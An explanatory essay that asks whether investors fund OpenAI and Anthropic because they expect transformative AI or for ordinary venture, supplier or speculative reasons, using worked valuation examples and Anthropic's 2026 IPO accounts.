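# Why investors fund frontier AI companies: expectations of transformative AI or ordinary venture finance

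## The companies, the money and the competing explanations

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Training and running these models takes enormous computing power. The two largest independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have raised tens of billions of dollars at a time to pay for it.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). OpenAI was then raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss, excluding some costs, of $10.9 billion (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Anthropic was much closer to breaking even,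 with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of almost $17 billion, but its new shareholders were also paying mostly for future profits.

Venture investors have funded loss-making companies for decades without expecting them to remake the economy, so such prices alone don't show that investors expect AI to do so.

### Which developers need outside money

Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta trains its models in-house. Both groups can pay for much of this work out of advertising profits. Alphabet's shares also cover a search engine, a video site and a cloud business, so their price is a poor guide to what investors think the AI laboratory is worth. Elon Musk's xAI used to raise its own money, but in February 2026 it merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, whose shareholders now own both businesses. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put SpaceX's value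 at $800 billion the year before and $1.25 trillion after the merger.

Oreskovic pointed out that Anthropic is the first publicly listed developer whose whole business is frontier models. OpenAI is still private and has postponed its listing until 2027. By July 2026 it had promised to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centres, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), which cites The Information, a technology news site.

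The line between the two groups is not sharp. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. But Google could cancel the expansion and remain very profitable. OpenAI could not keep spending at its present rate for long without new investors, so its investors' reasons, and those of Anthropic's investors, are the ones worth examining.

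### Funds, rounds, valuations and losses

A venture fund is a pool of money with a fixed life, usually about ten years. Pension funds, university endowments, state investment funds and rich families put money in. The fund's managers buy shares in young companies and later sell them. They typically charge a yearly fee of around 2% and keep about a fifth of the profit.

Suppose a fund with $200 million invests $20 million in each of ten companies, including Alder, an invented AI developer. In Alder's funding round, which is a sale of new shares to investors, the fund buys 2 million shares at $10 each. The founders hold the other 8 million. At $10 each, the 10 million shares total $100 million, which is Alder's post-money valuation. This is the value of the whole company, including the new money, implied by the price of its newest shares.

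Alder's $100 million valuation is calculated from a single purchase, in which one buyer paid $20 million for a fifth of the company. Large companies are valued the same way. When Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion "including the investment" (Fortune, 2026), the buyers took just under 7% of the company, and their price set the value of the other 93%. Shares sold in private rounds often carry a right to be repaid before older shares, so this method can overstate what the older shares would sell for.

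Two years later Alder has a working product. It sells 2.5 million new shares to other investors at $40 each, raising $100 million and lifting its valuation to $500 million. The fund's stake is now worth $80 million on paper, though the fund has received no cash. If the product had failed, the new investors could have declined to invest, and the fund would have lost only its $20 million. This is called staged financing. Investors provide money in successive rounds, and before each one they can look at the results and stop.

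The following year, Alder takes in $50 million from customers. It spends $100 million in cash on computing, salaries and research, and pays its staff a further $10 million in shares. In late December it buys $30 million of servers, and its accountants will spread that cost over the years Alder uses them. Alder had also borrowed $50 million through convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders may exchange for shares, in this case at $40 each. During the year the share price doubles to $80, so the notes are now worth $100 million and Alder has to book the extra $50 million as a loss.

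So Alder's loss for the year depends on which loss one means (figures in millions of dollars):

| | Operating loss | Net loss | Cash burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from customers | +50 | +50 | +50 |
| Computing, salaries and research | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Pay in shares | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Rise in the value of the notes | 0 | −50 | 0 |
| Servers bought in December | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| Result | −60 | −110 | −80 |

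The operating loss is the cost of running the business, including research, minus revenue. Companies often publish an adjusted version that leaves out items they choose, usually pay in shares. Alder's adjusted operating loss would be $50 million, an adjusted operating margin of −100%. The net loss also includes everything else, such as interest and changes in the value of financial instruments. Alder's net loss is so large because of a fair-value charge, the non-cash loss on the notes, which arose because investors had come to think more highly of the company. Cash burn is the cash Alder used beyond what its business brought in, and it determines how soon Alder must raise more money from investors.

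Confusing operating loss with net loss can give a misleading picture of a company's spending. In June 2026, TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reported OpenAI's operating loss, which was about $34 billion of spending less $13 billion of revenue. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026), published the same month, gave the net loss for the same year, about $38.5 billion. Anthropic is a more extreme case. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but most of that came from the accounting for its convertible notes rather than from money spent.

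Alder finally holds an initial public offering (IPO), in which it lists on a stock exchange and sells shares to the public. By then, the lenders have exchanged their notes for shares and the staff have received theirs. Alder sells 1 million new shares at $100 each, which brings the total to 15 million and makes the company worth $1.5 billion. After the waiting period that early holders usually face, the fund sells its 2 million shares at the same price for $200 million, ten times what it paid.

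Suppose six of the fund's other nine companies fail and three return exactly what the fund put in. The fund ends with $260 million, $200 million of it from Alder. Investors call such returns skewed because a few investments earn most of the profit. The fund's managers could have been right to buy Alder shares even if they thought the company would probably fail. Alder did not need to make a profit while the fund owned it, but somebody had to pay more for the shares than the fund had.

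An IPO also changes who the investors are. Before its listing there was "no public market" for Anthropic's shares, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before they list. Buyers were mostly funds, large institutions and other companies. In that draft, Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares, while existing holders would sell about 24 million of their own and keep the proceeds. Staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for private individuals, as Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Index funds come later, and with them the 401(k) plans in which many Americans save for retirement, as Revell (2026) described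 in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*. Index funds buy a share because it is in the index, so some of Anthropic's future owners will have no view about AI.

### Four explanations

Transformative AI is AI that causes a large, lasting change in economic growth or living standards, or that threatens human survival. People often use the term alongside artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, although definitions of AGI vary across contracts and forecasts. AGI refers to a machine's abilities rather than its effects on the world, so it could exist for some years before growth changed much. An investor who believes in transformative AI is buying a share in an economy unlike the present one, and a loss of $10 billion a quarter looks small compared with a claim on a large part of the world's future work.

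Ordinary venture investors don't need to expect transformative AI. They need a market that might become very large, a company that might lead it, and a later buyer for the shares. GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, led an earlier $30 billion round in Anthropic, and in GIC's announcement its head of private equity called Anthropic "the clear category leader in enterprise AI". An investor could say the same about a maker of accounting software, though a press release is weak evidence of what anyone privately believes. The size of the sums is harder to explain as ordinary venture investing. Alder's fund made ten times its money starting from a valuation of $100 million, whereas the buyers at $965 billion would need Anthropic to be worth more than $9 trillion to do as well. Those buyers must either accept a much smaller multiple or expect something out of the ordinary.

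Supplier finance is investment in a developer by the companies that sell it chips or computing. Imagine that a chip maker buys $30 million of Alder's shares and Alder spends the money on that maker's chips. If the chips cost $15 million to make, the chip maker has in effect paid $15 million for shares worth $30 million, so it can pay a share price that other investors would refuse. This discount is real only if Alder would not have bought the chips anyway. Suppliers are among the developers' backers. Seven strategic partners, including Google and the chip maker Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting stock at its IPO price, and Nvidia and Amazon took part in OpenAI's $122 billion round of March 2026.

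Another possible motive is speculation on resale, in which an investor buys because they expect the price to rise and cares little about what the company will eventually earn. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anyone who had obtained shares at the IPO price of $83 could sell that afternoon for 17% more, whatever they thought of AI, while anyone who bought at the opening was down about 13%. American IPOs have tended to rise on their first day for decades, so a jump of this size does not prove there was a mania. Speculation is also hard to separate from venture investing, since venture funds too make their money by selling to someone else. The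 difference is that a speculator expects the price to rise because other people's enthusiasm will last, rather than because the company's prospects will improve.

All of these explanations can be true at once, even for a single funding round. According to *Anthropic raises $65 billion, nears $1T valuation ahead of IPO* (2026), the buyers in Anthropic's $65 billion round included the venture firm Sequoia Capital, the asset managers Fidelity and Baillie Gifford, and the memory-chip makers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Large cloud companies had promised $15 billion of the total earlier, including $5 billion from Amazon. An asset manager and a memory-chip maker probably had different reasons for buying. Investors may also disagree about the price. Deutscher noted that one Anthropic shareholder reportedly suggested a valuation nearer $1 trillion than $1.5 trillion before the IPO.

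A single investor can also have both motives. Suppose an investor thinks Anthropic has a 5% chance of being worth $20 trillion because AI has transformed the economy, and otherwise expects to lose everything. The expected value is $1 trillion, so the investor would roughly break even on average at the May valuation, ignoring the wait for a return. This is ordinary venture reasoning, but all of the expected value comes from an outcome the investor thinks very unlikely. Transformative AI is therefore part of the reason for the purchase, even though it would be odd to call the investor a believer in it.

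### Three claims about AI

People arguing about these valuations often treat three different claims as one: that AI will be a very profitable product, that one company will dominate the market, and that AI will transform the economy. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

A product can make its owners rich without much changing the economy's growth rate, as search advertising did. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies, estimated that to justify its $965 billion valuation, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with 40% to 50% left after the direct costs of providing the service. That would be extraordinary for a company founded in 2021, but it is roughly the scale of Apple's sales, and Apple reached that scale without changing the world economy's growth rate.

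AI could also change the economy enormously while its developers earn little. If several companies offer models of similar quality, customers will take the cheapest, and prices will fall towards the cost of computing. The gains then go to the businesses and people who use AI. There are already signs of such competition. The Straits Times gave "aggressive price cuts" as one reason for OpenAI's recovery in 2026.

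Dominance matters a great deal to investors who hold shares in only one AI developer. Axios judged a winner-take-all market unlikely and expected most large institutions to own shares in a range of the big AI companies. Investors with such a range don't need to guess the winner, but they still need the developers, taken together, to earn good profits.

Even a dominant company in a transformed economy might not pass the gains on to its shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' interests with those of other people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios wrote that this might lead some investors to pay less for the stock. Governments may also want a share of the gains, and are likely to want more of them the more AI changes the economy. In June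 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an American sovereign wealth fund that would receive half the stock of the big AI companies.

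## What each explanation predicts

### Why venture investors put up with losses

Economists' theory of why investors fund loss-making companies long predates commercial chatbots and doesn't depend on assumptions about AI. It starts from the fact that even good investors can't tell in advance which companies will succeed. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, looked at American start-ups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times what investors had put in, but they accounted for about half of all the money returned. At one large and successful venture firm, the scores partners gave companies when they first invested had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual returns.

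Investors with so little foresight can still do well if they can find out cheaply whether a company is working. Kerr and colleagues imagine a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. It returns $100 on average, so nobody should fund it. Now suppose investors can first run a test that comes out well one time in ten. After a good result, the project has a 10% chance of success and is worth $1,000 on average, $890 more than it costs. After a bad result, the investor keeps the $110. Since a good result comes one time in ten, the investor should pay up to $89 for the test. At any lower price, the test makes the project worth pursuing, even though its overall chance of success is still 1%.

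Staged financing applies this idea to whole companies. Each round pays for a test, such as whether the technology works or whether customers will buy it, and gives investors the option of paying for the next one. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) studied 794 venture-backed firms and found that investors check on companies more often in industries with few tangible assets and heavy research spending. Frequent funding rounds at an AI laboratory are therefore consistent with ordinary venture finance.

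The theory fits today's frontier developers less well than a young software company, because options are most valuable when tests are cheap. Kerr and colleagues noted that venture firms largely gave up on solar and biofuel producers, which had to build large plants before anyone knew whether the technology would be profitable. Frontier models are also expensive to test, and long computing contracts weaken investors' right to stop. Investors could refuse OpenAI another round, but the company would still be committed to spending more than $665 billion on chips and data centres.

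Some start-ups lose money to win customers rather than to gain information. In a market with room for only a few winners, a start-up may sell below cost to get ahead of its rivals. Wansley and Weinstein call the extreme version "venture predation". *Venture Predation* (2023), their summary in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, uses Uber as its case. A company first prices below cost until its rivals leave, then raises prices to recover its losses. Early investors can profit even if the company never recovers them, as long as later investors think it will and buy their shares. Driving out Google or Meta would be hard, since both can fund AI from advertising, but OpenAI's early backers could still profit by selling their shares to investors who think it possible.

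Uncertainty itself can also raise the price of a young company. Pastor and Veronesi (2002), in *Stock Valuation and Learning about Profitability*, compare two firms that each start with $1 million of capital. One will grow by 10% a year for certain, and the other by either 5% or 15% a year, with equal probability. After ten years the first has $2.59 million. The second has either $1.63 million or $4.05 million, which averages $2.84 million because compounding raises the high outcome by more than it lowers the low one. In American data from 1963 to 2000, they found that investors valued one-year-old firms that paid no dividends over 12% more highly than otherwise identical two-year-old firms. They attribute the difference to the extra year of results, which removes some of the uncertainty.

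An investor with modest average expectations can pay a very high price for a share if the best case is extreme enough. Pastor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, take a share that costs 50 times its next yearly dividend and investors who require a return of 20% a year. If everyone knows how fast the dividend will grow, it has to grow by 18% a year for ever to justify the price. If growth could be anything up to about seven percentage points above or below its average, an average of 13.06% is enough. But about two-thirds of the share's value then comes from the top tenth of the range, where dividends grow by nearly 19% to 20% a year for ever. No company could do that without outgrowing the economy. The example is only an illustration, and in their full model competition eventually reduces profits. Beltratti and Bezzecchi (2026), in *AI, the market, and the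 value of possible worlds*, apply the same reasoning to AI, which they think has greatly widened the range of possible futures.

### What a small chance of transformation is worth

An investor can write the case for transformative AI as a sum over possible outcomes:

V = Σ p × payoff / (1 + r)^T

V is the company's value today. For each outcome, p is its probability, the payoff is what the company would then be worth, and T is the number of years until it happens. r is the yearly return the investor requires. If r is 15%, $4.05 in ten years is worth $1 today.

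Suppose a hypothetical developer has a 5% chance of transforming the economy and being worth $50 trillion in ten years, and a 40% chance of being a very successful ordinary company worth $5 trillion. Otherwise it is worth nothing. With future values divided by 4.05 to discount them to today, the transformative outcome contributes 0.05 × 50 / 4.05, or about $0.62 trillion, and ordinary success contributes 0.40 × 5 / 4.05, or about $0.49 trillion. The company is therefore worth about $1.11 trillion today, and 56% of that value comes from the transformative outcome, despite its 5% probability.

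A $50 trillion company valued at 25 times its yearly profit would have to earn $2 trillion a year, about 6% of current US GDP. It is hard to see how a company could do that in an economy like today's. At the same multiple, a $5 trillion company would have to earn $200 billion a year, which is enormous but comparable to the profits of the largest technology companies.

The result is very sensitive to the 5%. The table below changes it and keeps the 40% chance of ordinary success fixed.

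| Chance of a $50 trillion company | Value of that chance today | Value of the whole company | Share due to transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0.49 trillion | 0% |
| 1% | $0.12 trillion | $0.62 trillion | 20% |
| 2% | $0.25 trillion | $0.74 trillion | 33% |
| 5% | $0.62 trillion | $1.11 trillion | 56% |
| 10% | $1.24 trillion | $1.73 trillion | 71% |

Each extra percentage point of probability adds about $124 billion, and nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 5% one. If transformation took fifteen years instead of ten, the 5% chance would be worth half as much, $310 billion.

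An outsider can't infer what investors believe from the price alone. On these numbers, Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 is consistent with a 3.8% chance of transformation and a 40% chance of ordinary success. The rise to $1.5 trillion in November could reflect an increase in the chance of transformation to 8.1%, or an increase in the chance of ordinary success to 83% with the chance of transformation unchanged.

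The formula also treats a dollar as equally useful in every future. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents mostly wrote to Chen's specification, drops that assumption. In its model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but cuts the typical household's consumption by a quarter, because the gains go to people who own private AI companies. Listed AI shares do well in that event, so households buy them as insurance. If the yearly chance of a leap is 1%, listed AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. The risk of extinction makes the insurance less valuable, because no one would survive to benefit from it. If a fifth of leaps ended in extinction, listed AI shares would cost 1.7 times as much as other shares per dollar of dividends.

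These buyers will pay more for an AI company's shares because they expect transformative AI to make them poorer. They can't buy private stakes, so the argument applies better to Anthropic's shares since its listing than to its earlier funding rounds. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds that people who expect transformative AI accept lower returns because they see strategic value in owning wealth. In the example, lowering the required return from 15% to 10% a year substantially raises the value of the 5% chance, to $0.96 trillion.

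### Why losses and fast fundraising fit both accounts

A venture investor expects a young company to lose money, because it is paying for tests and customers before the revenue arrives. A believer in transformative AI also expects losses, because the technology is some years away and a rival might reach it first. Both have reasons to want the company to raise money quickly. The venture investor wants it to expand once it has passed a test, and the believer thinks it could lose its lead if it delays. OpenAI's loss of $10.9 billion in a quarter is unsurprising under either explanation, so it gives little reason to prefer one.

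Some researchers treat heavy spending as a sign that companies believe in transformative AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts the more than $300 billion a year that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were putting into AI infrastructure as evidence that they expected transformative capabilities. It also notes that a company may spend because it would be catastrophic if a competitor developed those capabilities first. A company with that fear must think transformative AI is possible, but it could consider the probability very small.

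Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate how much growth the spending implies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle made $381 billion in capital investments in 2025 and are forecast to make about $755 billion in 2026. They calculate that if these companies expect at least to break even, productivity in the AI sector must rise to about 2.7 times its previous level. That would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, or a little over one point a year. Their most dramatic scenario adds 58 points, but to match the range of industry forecasts, it assumes further leaps of the same size, each with a 50% chance in a given year. The spending alone therefore implies a strong boom, and most of the growth in the dramatic scenario comes from the forecasts.

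### Observations that could tell them apart

Better evidence would come from situations where the explanations predict different investor behavior. The table shows what to expect if each explanation were the main one.

| Observation | Ordinary venture investing | Transformative AI | Supplier finance | Speculation on resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding continues without revenue | Only while the company passes other tests | Yes, while its models keep improving | Yes, while it keeps buying from the supplier | Yes, while new buyers pay more |
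| Contract terms tied to AGI | Rare | Common, and worth paying for | Rare; terms concern purchases | Rare; terms concern when holders can sell |
| Valuations beyond any ordinary market | No | Yes | Too high, but only by what the supplier's profit can cover | Yes, with sharp swings |
| Rising long-term interest rates | No | Yes, if enough investors share the belief | Slightly, through heavy borrowing | Yes, during the boom |
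| Funding ignores missed commercial targets | No; investors pay less or stop | Yes, if research is going well | Yes, if orders hold up | Yes, until confidence breaks |

Ordinary venture investors also fund companies without revenue, so missing revenue is limited evidence that investors expect transformative AI. Kerr and colleagues describe how a biotechnology start-up can run an experiment that raises a drug's chance of success from 0.1% to 5%, then sell the project to a pharmaceutical company before any patient has paid for the drug. Ordinary investors will fund that experiment because they know who the buyer would be. Investment in an AI laboratory with no revenue and no obvious buyer would be harder to explain without expectations of transformative AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both have large revenues, so neither provides a clean test.

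A contract term about AGI may not show that an investor expects transformative AI. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as the point at which OpenAI generates at least $100 billion in profit. An investor who had never thought about transformative AI could have agreed to that commercial target. Both sides could also easily agree to a term they thought would never apply. A term would be better evidence if one side had given up something valuable to get it.

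Supplier finance can explain a high valuation only up to a limit. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI, which then spent most of it on Microsoft's cloud service, according to the technology site Built In. Alder's chip maker, whose chips cost half their selling price to make, could pay at most twice what the shares were worth without losing money.

Suppliers can also support a company without buying its shares, and this support may not show up in its valuation. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy unsold capacity through early 2032 from CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* describes this as turning chips into collateral that lenders would accept. One sign of supplier finance is that support grows when other lenders hold back. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026)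 reported that six large financial firms were planning to lend $500 billion to Nvidia's customers, which Nvidia said had been struggling to find finance. Nvidia's part in arranging the loans fits that pattern, although the lenders would still need their own reasons to expect repayment.

Long-term interest rates look like a cleaner test, because they don't depend on the fortunes of a single company. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that expecting either explosive growth or extinction should push rates up, because people would have less reason to save. But the effect might be small: in Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-run growth of about 7% a year raises the risk-free rate by only about half a percentage point, because the future also becomes much more uncertain and people want safe assets. So investors could expect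 transformative AI even if interest rates stayed flat.

A rise in interest rates wouldn't prove that investors expect transformative AI, because speculation alone can raise rates, even when the technology is real. In *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, Caballero (2026) models a boom in which investors become too optimistic and push up share prices, which speeds up investment. The extra demand for funds keeps interest rates higher for as long as the boom lasts. Prices eventually fall, but if the economy has built enough AI capital by then, the capital stays and supports higher wages and lower interest rates than before the boom.

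For the same reason, a crash in AI shares would not show that AI had failed. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". Speculation is also hard to identify before a crash. Prices that rose while profits stagnated would suggest it, but Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, found AI companies' profits and share prices rising together. Investors also bid up a company's price when they learn that it is better than they thought, and many statistical tests can't distinguish this from speculation.

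Missed commercial targets are probably the most useful of these observations, especially when research is going well. If a developer's revenue came in at half its forecast in the same year that its new model made a large scientific advance, a venture investor would offer less money or a lower price, while a believer in transformative AI might well offer more. It would be just as informative if revenue beat the forecast but the models stopped improving, because the venture investor would be pleased and the believer would want to sell.

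It also matters who provides the money after a missed target. Existing investors sometimes keep funding a failing company because they don't want to admit a mistake. Kerr and colleagues explain that venture firms guard against this by bringing in new investors at each round to reassess the company. A new outside investor who pays a higher price after a commercial disappointment is therefore better evidence of belief than an existing investor who does the same, provided that the new investor isn't a supplier and doesn't plan to sell within months.

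### Is a long shot already a belief in transformative AI?

One could object that this is a false choice, because venture investors buy small chances of huge payoffs and transformative AI is one such chance. By this argument, anyone who buys OpenAI shares for ordinary venture reasons already holds the transformative view, whether or not they would put it that way.

But an investor can make a huge return without the company having a huge effect on the economy. In 1999 Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google. By 2005 its stake was worth over $4 billion, 320 times what it had paid, as Kerr and colleagues recount. Google could return that much because it was worth so little at the start. The same multiple on Anthropic's $965 billion valuation would come to about $309 trillion, more than twice what the world produces in a year.

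Late investors could reasonably hope to double or triple their money if the company succeeds as an ordinary business, but that return justifies investing only if they think success is fairly likely. If they think it is unlikely, they need a larger payoff than ordinary business success could provide.

One can test whether an investor depends on transformative AI by removing that outcome from the valuation and asking whether they would still buy. In the worked example, the company is worth $1.11 trillion with the outcome included and $0.49 trillion without it. At a price of $0.4 trillion, the investor would buy either way, so the 5% chance of transformative AI doesn't affect the decision. At $0.965 trillion, the investor buys only because of that chance. The objection is therefore wrong about investors who bought at low prices, but it becomes more convincing as the price rises, even if nobody's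 beliefs change.

Investors who pay a high price for a small chance of transformative AI may not believe in that chance as strongly as the price implies. In a student thesis, Dedyo considers whether AI shares attract people with "lottery preferences", who will pay more than a rational price for a remote chance of a large gain. Such a person might think the chance of transformation is 1% but pay as though it were 5%. Other investors may never have estimated the chance. In a remark quoted by Pastor and Veronesi, the fund manager Bill Miller defended Amazon's share price in 1999 by saying that "being wrong isn't very costly, and being right has a high payoff".

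Bad news from research could help distinguish these investors. An investor who really reasoned from a 5% chance, and then lowers it to 1%, should cut their valuation in the example from $1.11 trillion to $0.62 trillion, even if the developer's sales are on target. An investor who was mainly buying a lottery ticket may hardly react.

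## What the published accounts show about losses and cash

While OpenAI and Anthropic were both private, outsiders learned about their losses mainly from leaks. Anthropic published the first full set of accounts from either company on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its IPO. A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added accounts for the third quarter.

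Filed accounts deserve more trust than leaks because shareholders can sue a company that misstates its figures in a prospectus, but they can still contain errors. American regulators don't vouch for a prospectus's accuracy, and Anthropic's accounts for the first nine months of 2026 are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

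Leaked figures can vary in accuracy, even within one report. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, published before Anthropic's third-quarter accounts, that gave revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Anthropic then reported almost the same revenue but a margin of 15%. OpenAI's figures all come from press reports, so they could contain errors of this size.

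### From a $567 million loss to a $23 billion loss

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion and spent $17.5 billion running the business, including research. Its net loss was 41 times its operating loss. The table shows the steps from operating loss to net loss, in millions of dollars.

| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16,286 | 16,956 | 33,242 |
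| Operating expenses | −16,979 | −17,523 | −34,502 |
| Operating loss | −693 | −567 | −1,260 |
| Fair-value charges | about −72,400 | −21,936 | about −94,300 |
| Everything else | about −7,700 | −788 | about −8,400 |
| Net loss | −80,748 | −23,291 | −104,039 |

Rijo took the revenue and operating losses from the filing. The third quarter's charge and net loss come from 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the amended filing. The first half's charge comes from an interview with a PitchBook analyst, summarised in EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026). The operating expenses and "everything else" were calculated by subtraction. The total for the charges matches the $94 billion reported for the nine months in ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

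Nearly all of the net loss comes from notes that convert into shares. As with the invented company Alder, a rising share price made the notes more valuable, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss even though it had paid nothing out.

The older shareholders bear a cost because the lenders receive shares worth far more than the original loan. But they would have given up just as much if the lenders had bought those shares at the start, and the accounts would then have shown no loss. The size of Anthropic's net loss depends heavily on the legal form of some of its investors' funding, and also on whether its share price rises or falls. If investors had lost faith in Anthropic and halved its valuation, it would have booked a gain on the same notes and might have reported a large profit.

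This was already happening a year earlier. Anthropic had a net loss of $12.1 billion on revenue of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti* (2026). Its computing and infrastructure costs that quarter were about $2.1 billion, calculated from the growth rate that 财经网 gives, so most of the loss must have come from something else, most likely the notes. Mowshowitz describes the notes as already converted in effect. Once they are ordinary shares, rises in Anthropic's share price will no longer produce losses.

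The notes don't account for everything below the operating line. In the first half, about $7.7 billion of the net loss came from neither operations nor the notes' revaluation as PitchBook measured it. In most companies' accounts, such a remainder consists of interest, tax, and gains or losses on other financial instruments. It is small beside $80.7 billion but eleven times the operating loss.

### Why Anthropic went back to an operating loss

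Williams (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, revenue rose by $5.4 billion, but operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion.

Computing accounts for most of that. It cost Anthropic about $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and about $9.9 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Anthropic calls the ratio of revenue to these costs its "compute efficiency". In the last quarter of 2025, it brought in less than 70 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. That rose to about $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.71 in the third.

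Anthropic blames short-term contracts. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that the company usually books computing 12 to 18 months before it needs it, but demand exceeded its plans. So it rented $5.0 billion of capacity at short notice and at much higher prices. Only the extra cost of renting at short notice was avoidable, because Anthropic used the computers to serve customers and train models and would have needed them anyway. If long-term contracts would have cost half as much, which is just a guess for illustration, Anthropic would have saved $2.5 billion and made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion.

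Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the two quarters, according to a company estimate quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is slightly more than the operating loss, so Anthropic would have broken even if it had kept its prices and sold as much. At higher prices, though, it would presumably have sold somewhat less.

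Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million is about 3% of revenue. Revenue and operating costs were each around $17 billion, so modestly higher revenue or lower costs would have produced a profit. The headlines about the company's return to losses were accurate, but investors can learn more from the growth of revenue and computing costs behind it.

### How the adjusted margin reaches 15%

Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating profit that leaves out two kinds of expense. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) gives both in millions of dollars.

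| Third quarter of 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | −567 |
| Pay in shares, added back | about +1,070 |
| Non-cash charitable contributions, added back | about +1,960 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 2,463 |
| As a share of $16,956 million of revenue | 14.5%, which rounds to 15% |

Anthropic makes these contributions to match its employees' donations to charity. They used no cash in the quarter and have little to do with whether selling AI is profitable. But if the matching continues at this rate, shareholders will keep bearing the expense.

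Pay in shares is harder to dismiss, because engineers who receive shares would demand more cash without them, and each new share reduces everyone else's stake in the company. At the end of September, Anthropic also had $32.3 billion of share pay that it had promised but not yet counted as an expense. Spread evenly over four years, that would be about $2 billion a quarter, nearly twice the present charge. The adjusted margin could therefore stay at 15% while the operating margin gets worse.

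Counting share-based pay as a cost but excluding the donations gives an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. The same transactions therefore give a margin of −3%, 8% or 15% for the quarter, depending on which expenses are counted as part of the business.

Adjusted operating profit rose from $2.24 billion in the second quarter to $2.46 billion in the third, while the unadjusted result fell by $1.5 billion. Both measures fell relative to sales, with the adjusted margin down from 19% in the second quarter.

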